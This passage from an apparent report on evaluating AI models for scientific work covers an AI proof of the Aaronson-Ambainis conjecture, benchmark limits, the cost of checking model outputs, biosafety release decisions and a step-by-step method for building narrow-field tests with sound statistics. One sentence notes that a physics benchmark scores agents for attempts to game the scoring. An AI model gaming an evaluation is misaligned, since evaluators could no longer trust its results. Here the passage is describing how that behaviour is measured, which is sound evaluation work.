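Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.2²/2, or 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02, for the same reason.

Let d be the polynomial's degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term, and let v be its variance across all strings. Under the conjecture, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however long the string is. If the conjecture is true, a low-degree polynomial whose value varies can't depend only slightly on each of a huge number of bits.

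This limits what quantum computers can do. If a quantum computer reads its input T times before answering yes or no, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate it in steps:

1. It finds the bit with the most influence on the polynomial and reads it.
2. It substitutes the bit's value, which leaves a simpler polynomial.
3. It repeats this until the polynomial is nearly constant, and then knows roughly how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes.

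Because an influential bit always exists, the number of readings grows only as a power of T. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings with exponentially fewer readings, except on a small fraction of strings.

PSI's system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, argues that the proof can be trusted because Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it, and because human experts worked through and understood it. The proof builds on earlier human results, as most proofs do, but researchers had been trying to prove the conjecture since 2009.

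A question set with reference answers could not have included this problem, because nobody had an answer to it. Benchmarks can include unsolved problems if an expert or a program can check the solutions, as in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. But exam-style benchmarks contain only questions that someone has already solved, and scores on a saturated one, such as GPQA Diamond, can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the level of the questions.

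Benchmarks also usually give a model one attempt and a limited time. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance. Such a model would score 1% on a benchmark, but with 300 attempts and a program like Lean to pick out the correct proof, it would probably solve the problem. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake, so the formula shows only how far the success rates for one attempt and for many attempts can diverge.

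The success does not mean that the model would solve most open problems in the field. Companies announce the proofs they find, and PSI does not say how many problems its system failed to solve. Aaronson also does not know how much PSI's research system contributed beyond the model. But later that month, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) described other AI proofs, of the Riemann hypothesis and of several major results in theoretical computer science.

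Expert judgement became outdated just as quickly. In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI could help a specialist who was stuck but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper in this area (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The results may differ from those of Epoch's research test because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a system can keep searching until it finds a valid one. In Epoch's test, the agents measured success by training scores that varied by chance, and extra attempts helped them find lucky runs instead of better methods. Much of nuclear and fusion science resembles Epoch's test, because experiments are slow, expensive and noisy.

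### Deciding whether a model is useful or safe

A question set estimates how often a model is right, but the model's usefulness also depends on how long its answers take to check. Suppose a specialist needs w hours to do a task alone and c hours to check each of the model's attempts, and a share p of the attempts are correct. The specialist will spend an average of c/p hours on checking for each correct result, so the model saves time only if c/p is less than w. If the task takes 160 hours, 5% of attempts are correct and each check takes one hour, the specialist spends an average of 20 hours per correct result and saves 140. If each check takes ten hours, the average rises to 200 hours, and working alone is faster.

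A model that scores poorly on fusion calculations could still be valuable for finding designs that a reliable simulation can test in minutes. A model with a much higher score could waste researchers' time when they use it to interpret unusual measurements, because checking an explanation may take as long as finding one. A laboratory can test whether a model saves time by timing its staff with and without it.

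Developers and governments use biology question sets to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. If they treat a high score as proof of danger, they may restrict a model that gives novices little practical help. Releasing a model because it scored low could be a far worse mistake and harder to reverse, since the model may become dangerous once a skilled team gives it tools, time and many attempts. A high score is therefore a good reason to test a model more closely, and clearing a model requires more evidence than a low score.

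A reassuring trial result is also not enough if the trial's conditions differ from those of the release. Hong and colleagues caution against using their biology trial to estimate the worst case. Its participants were novices with four hours of training in using models, and the models dated from mid-2025. A safety decision about a current model needs a test of that model with the tools people will connect to it and users at least as skilled as those who might misuse it.

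## How to build a test of understanding for a narrow field

A laboratory that wants to know which model understands its field usually has to build its own test, because general benchmark scores can't separate closely matched models and few narrow fields have a good benchmark. Building one takes seven steps, each of which avoids a fault found in earlier benchmarks.

| Step | Fault it removes | Main cost |
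|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the competence and its parts | A score that nobody can interpret | Specialists' time, and a narrower claim |
| 2. Map the field's topics and tasks | Gaps that nobody notices | A survey of people who do the work |
| 3. Sample items from the map | Too many items on whatever is easiest to write | Writers have to tackle awkward subjects |
| 4. Have specialists write and cross-check items | Wrong or ambiguous reference answers | Hours of expert time per item |
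| 5. Keep a private set | Contamination | Outsiders can't inspect the items |
| 6. Mark with a validated rubric | Credit for familiar wording, or for a right number from wrong physics | Experts have to mark a sample by hand |
| 7. Report each part separately | Averages that hide weaknesses | Many more items |

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, a framework from Idaho National Laboratory (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026), recommends matching the effort put into testing to the risk of the use. On that principle, a program that finds old reports needs less testing than one that advises reactor operators.

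### From a definition to a sample of the field

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Understands hydrogeology" is too vague to test. A better definition is that a language model, given data from an unfamiliar site, can choose a flow model, calculate with it, explain an observation and recognise when the flow model no longer applies. Each of these four abilities needs its own test items. The definition should also state what it leaves out, such as drilling or chemical sampling.

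The map then lists what specialists work on and what they do with it. For *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 tasks in biology and drug development, OpenAI's researchers first asked practising scientists which kinds of work they did most often. They grouped the replies into seven kinds of work, such as designing experiments and weighing evidence, and crossed these with seven branches of biology (Liu, Ho and colleagues). Published papers are another guide. For *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 1,000 recent biology papers to find out which databases researchers use. Experts then added more, bringing the list to 43 sources.

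A test planned only by topic would miss large differences in how well models do on different tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, records that the best models beat the average chemist on ChemBench's questions, while leading models scored below 20% when asked to replicate whole astrophysics papers.

Quotas for each combination of topic and task stop writers from favouring subjects where questions are easier to write. *FrontierScience*, by Wang and colleagues, has more olympiad questions in physics and chemistry than in biology because a program must be able to check the answers, and such questions are easier to write in those two subjects. Quotas can be based on how often specialists do a task or how much harm a mistake would cause. Each quota also has to be large enough to give a meaningful score. Only nine *LifeSciBench* tasks concern scientific communication,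 which is too few.

### Writing, checking and marking

Two people should be able to agree on every answer. When the two researchers vetting a fusion question disagreed, Radha and colleagues reworded it or added context, taking care not to give away the answer. *FrontierScience* had at least two reviewers for each research task and dropped questions when the writer and reviewer could not agree. The team chose 60 of more than 200 research tasks to publish.

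A reviewer who reads the reference answer first may accept it because it sounds plausible, so it is safer for the reviewer to solve the item first. This takes a lot of time. Wang and colleagues designed their 60 research tasks to take at least three to five hours each, so two reviewers who each solved all of them at four hours per task would need 480 hours in total.

*FrontierScience* also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, and says this is likely to bias the benchmark against those models relative to other companies' models. Selecting questions that models fail also picks up questions with faulty answer keys, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. A test for choosing between models should therefore select questions by their place on the map, regardless of which models fail them.

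Wang and colleagues keep some of their questions unpublished to track contamination. If a later model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, it may have been trained on the published ones. But experts chose the published questions from the full set, so the two groups may differ in quality or difficulty. Splitting the questions at random would avoid this. To keep the private questions private, the tester also has to run them on the laboratory's own computers or under a contract that bars the developer from training on them.

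Rubrics need the same checking as questions. Liu and colleagues print a *LifeSciBench* example in which a model receives data from a cervical tumour and has to recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies. The rubric favours drugs aimed at two molecules, NECTIN4 and HER3, but 15 of its 76 points are for discussing three other targets. A model that followed the instructions and discussed only the best two would lose about a fifth of the marks. Reviewers missed this problem even though they had checked every rubric for requirements that were not in the question.

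Specialists should also mark a random sample of answers by hand, without seeing the model judge's marks, then compare the marks answer by answer. If they find no serious disagreement in 60 answers, they can be 95% confident that the judge badly misjudges fewer than about 5% of answers. Score caps for critical errors, like those in the fusion benchmark, prevent an answer with a dangerous mistake from passing on its other merits.

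Separate results for each part of a test show where a model is unreliable. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, earned 57.6% of the available marks on *LifeSciBench* but reached the pass mark of 70% on only 36.1% of tasks. It passed 45.1% of text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with files or web links. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that the model passed only 14.8% of tasks that required a number, though OpenAI notes that exact answers leave less room for partial success. A biologist could reasonably use such a model to summarise evidence while checking every calculation.

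### A family of groundwater items

A test writer can base a set of linked items on Darcy's law. In the sand from the earlier example, water moves about 0.35 m a day at a gradient of 0.01 and a porosity of 0.25.

| Item | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | How long does water take to reach a well 100 m away? | About 290 days |
| Reworded | The same question in other words and units, with a pressure reading that is not needed | About 290 days |
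| Changed condition | A drought halves the gradient. How long does the water take now? | About 580 days |
| Limit | Drilling reveals a flooded cave passage between the site and the well. How long does the water take now? | The formula no longer applies, and a dye test would give the time |
| Diagnosis | Dye takes 580 days, although water levels show that the gradient is still 0.01. Why? | Probably lower conductivity, or dye that clings to the grains. A porosity of 0.5 would be unusual for sand |

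The diagnosis item shows why a second specialist is useful. A writer thinking only about Darcy's law could easily omit from the answer key that the dye clings to the grains, and graders would then mark a good answer wrong.

Suppose a test has 50 such families, each about a different principle or site, and two models both answer 80% of the items correctly. The first gets four items right in every family but always misses the limit item. The second gets every item right in 40 families and every item wrong in the other ten. If a family counts only when all five answers are right, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 80%. The first never recognises where a formula stops working, so users need to check its calculations on every topic. The second is reliable in most of the field, and users can see from its results which topics to avoid.

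Strict scoring also penalizes occasional slips, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, so the tester should publish the ordinary average as well. Another useful figure is the share of limit items a model gets right in families where it also got the base item right. This excludes models that can't do the calculation at all, so it better measures whether models that can use a formula avoid using it where it doesn't apply.

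### Control runs

Before using the items, the tester should try to answer them without using the ability they are meant to test. The thresholds below are matters of judgement, and the tester should set them before seeing which models would benefit.

- Show several models only the options, in shuffled order. With four options, 20 attempts should produce about five correct answers by chance, and ten or more would occur less than 2% of the time. An item that reaches ten needs new options or has to go. For a free-response item with data, hide the data instead, and reject the item if models still answer it correctly.
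- Type the question into a search engine. If one of the first ten results states the answer, the item tests looking up, so it belongs in the recall part of the test or nowhere.
- Reword the item and give both versions to specialists. If their answers differ, at least one version is ambiguous, and the item is unusable until someone repairs it. If the specialists agree but several models get only the original right, those models may have memorised it, and the new version should replace it.
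- Give the item to three capable people from another science, with an hour and the web but no chatbot. If two of them reach the right answer for sound reasons, the item does not require knowledge of the field.

Retrieval, which helped the weaker model in the fusion study, can be used as a finer version of the search test. If a weak model gets an item wrong from memory but regularly gets it right when given documents, the item probably tests knowledge more than reasoning.

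Specialists should take the test too. If qualified people can't agree on an answer, a model's failure on that question means little. Bean and colleagues found human comparisons for only 32.4% of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues point out that the research questions in *FrontierScience* are so specialised that a fair comparison might need experts from each question's specialty.

Testing people takes the most time. If three non-specialists each spent an hour on each of 250 items, the testing would take 750 person-hours. A laboratory could instead test a random sample of 50 items in 150 person-hours, which would show whether easy items are common but would not find all of them.

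### How many items are enough

For a model that answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, the margin is 9.8 percentage points either way with 100 items and 6.2 with 250.

Comparing two models usually takes more items. If both score near 50%, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d is roughly

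n = 7.85 × 0.5 × (1 − r)/d²

The factor 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The correlation r measures how far the two models succeed and fail on the same items. If each model answers a separate set of items, r is 0, and detecting a difference of five points takes about 1,570 items per model. If both answer the same items and r is 0.5, 785 are enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models item by item for this reason and because it requires nothing extra. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation.

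| Independent items | Margin for one model | Detectable gap, separate items | Detectable gap, same items (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 20 points | 14 points |
| 250 | ±6.2 points | 13 points | 9 points |
| 785 | ±3.5 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| 1,570 | ±2.5 points | 5 points | 3.5 points |

Asking each question several times also reduces the variance of the score, up to a point. In an example of Miller's, where answers are marked right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance. Even unlimited repeats would remove only two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

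The table assumes that items are independent, but items in the same family are not. A model that misunderstands Darcy's law may get all five groundwater items wrong for the same reason, so the five failures are not separate evidence. If each family has m items and marks within a family have a correlation of ρ, then n items give only as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With families of five and ρ at 0.5, 250 items are equivalent to about 83, and the margin of error at 50% accuracy grows from 6 points to nearly 11.

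Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, and nearly twice the simple one on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling each question together with all its rewordings. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true margins are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as reported.

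Family size is therefore a trade-off. With the same correlation, 125 families of two would be worth about 167 independent items, twice as many as 50 families of five, but would give less information about why a model fails. If a small field can supply only 250 items, its test is unlikely to separate two models whose scores differ by five points, but it can still detect large differences and show which kinds of mistake each model makes.

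### Three ways to obtain items

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists write items | High | Any task, including unpublished data, but only in the writers' own specialties | Shared blind spots and a preference for settled questions |
| A model generates items from textbooks | Low to draft, moderate to check | Whatever the books contain, mostly established material | Errors in the key, look-up questions and an advantage for related models |
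| A team assembles items from existing data | Low once the program works | Often very large, but only what others have recorded | Answers already online, and items that miss the field |

A test written by experts needs many people. For *LifeSciBench*, 173 scientists wrote 750 tasks, about four each, and another 453 experts reviewed them.

Test items are easy to generate, but checking them takes work. Fusion scientists reviewed 650 of the generated question-answer pairs that Radha and colleagues used to train Prospero, rewrote many and kept only 450. Bad pairs do more harm in a test than in a training set, because each one distorts the score.

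Assembling a test from existing material suits fields where experts have already recorded their judgements. For one part of *LABBench2*, Laurent and colleagues took 100 medical reviews that explained why certain studies were excluded, and asked models to give the reason. Princeton University's *SciConBench* pairs questions with conclusions written by experts, and had about 9,190 questions by August 2026. Its makers add new questions every month and block access to the source answers when agents search the web. It is harder to ensure that assembled questions are relevant to the field. SciCustom, for example, included off-topic chemistry questions.

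A laboratory can combine the methods. Specialists could write the base, limit and diagnosis items. A model could draft the rewordings and changed conditions for them to check, and existing records could supply a separate recall section. If measurements exist in a database, the laboratory can use a program to calculate the answers, as Han and colleagues did for solar cells.

### Tests that come closer to laboratory work

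*LABBench2* has 1,912 tasks and succeeds LAB-Bench, the 2024 biology benchmark that included LitQA2. Its tasks require free responses instead of LAB-Bench's multiple choice, and often require the model to find its own sources. In one part, experts introduce a mistake into a laboratory procedure, such as a wrong incubation temperature, that would ruin the experiment. The model is told how the experiment failed and must identify the mistake. This tests diagnosis with a definite answer, and the design would work equally well for a reactor test or a fusion target. In another part, the model designs a complete procedure for assembling DNA, and a program simulates the procedure to check whether it would work.

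*LABBench2* separates skills by changing how much help a model gets. The same kind of question about a scientific figure comes with the image, with the whole paper, or with neither. On Edison Scientific's leaderboard, GPT-5.2 scores 66.3% with the image, 64.4% with the paper and 42.6% when it has to find the paper itself. With about 100 questions in each version, the two-point drop could be chance, but the drop of more than 20 points is too large to be chance. GPT-5.2 therefore had more trouble finding the right paper than reading a figure inside a long document.

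GPT-5.2 also has the highest overall score, 60.9% with tools such as web search and 34.5% without them. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page dates these results to March 2026, so they don't cover the leading models of late 2026. The overall score is an odd average because it gives every part equal weight, regardless of size. Each of the 14 tasks in the DNA-assembly part counts as much as about 29 of the 400 questions in the sequence part. The best score on the assembly tasks, 35.7%, equals five out of 14. The sequence questions provide less information than 400 independent questions would, because they consist of 20 variants of each of 20 templates. If marks within a template had a correlation of only 0.2, the 400 questions would provide as much information as about 83 independent ones.

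*FrontierScience* has longer problems but does not require a model to find papers or handle files. Its research tasks are problems a scientist might face during a project, such as deriving how waves behave in a magnetised plasma whose electrons have different temperatures in different directions. The rubrics cover intermediate steps as well as the result. By May 2026, the highest score on Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, a page that collects published results, was Seed-2.0-Pro's 33.4%. Its lead of about eight points over GPT-5.2's 25% is only five tasks out of 60, so it could easily be due to chance.

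The gap between two newer models depends heavily on the test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026, that model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 60.3% on *LifeSciBench*, close to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.6% and 59.9%. On Terminal-Bench Science, where agents carry out scientific computing tasks, Astra scored 64.6% and Sol scored 22.4%. A laboratory that compared them only on questions and single written answers would have missed this nearly threefold difference in work it might need every day.

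*FrontierPhysics* (2026) goes further and has agents reconstruct whole research projects taken from its contributors' own work. Experts write rubrics for the physics, and general criteria cover invented facts, attempts to game the scoring, and whether the agent checked its results.

### What no test of this kind settles

A test with a reference answer can't settle a question on which specialists disagree, and the checks that remove bad items also remove disputed ones. *LifeSciBench*, for example, requires either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts. A rubric can reward a fair account of a dispute, including the evidence on each side and the measurement that might resolve it, but it can't reward the correct verdict, because nobody knows it yet. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) avoids the need for known answers by using open problems in theoretical science, but rival explanations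 of a noisy experiment may stay in dispute for years.

Written tests also miss skills that people learn through practical work. A model may spot a wrong temperature in a written procedure, but a technician may notice that a solution looks cloudy or a pump sounds wrong before anyone has written anything down. Laurent and colleagues list laboratory work and projects lasting days or weeks among the things *LABBench2* leaves out. Photographs and instrument readings can make a test more like laboratory work, but testing whether a model helps someone complete an experiment requires a trial in a laboratory.

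Very small fields may not have enough independent people to build the test. Suppose only 20 people in the world study a certain reactor material. If six write items, six review them and six take the test for comparison, only two are left. Many of the 20 may also have trained in the same few groups, and they could all approve a wrong answer because they share the assumption behind it. Specialists from neighbouring fields can check the mathematics and general physics but may not recognise that assumption.

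Future experiments partly solve this problem, because their results don't depend on who wrote the question. A laboratory can record each model's prediction before an experiment and compare it with the measurement. Radha and colleagues note that existing fusion facilities could check models' predictions this way. But such experiments are expensive and infrequent. At ten a year, a laboratory would need a decade to collect 100 results, and by then the models being compared would be long out of date.
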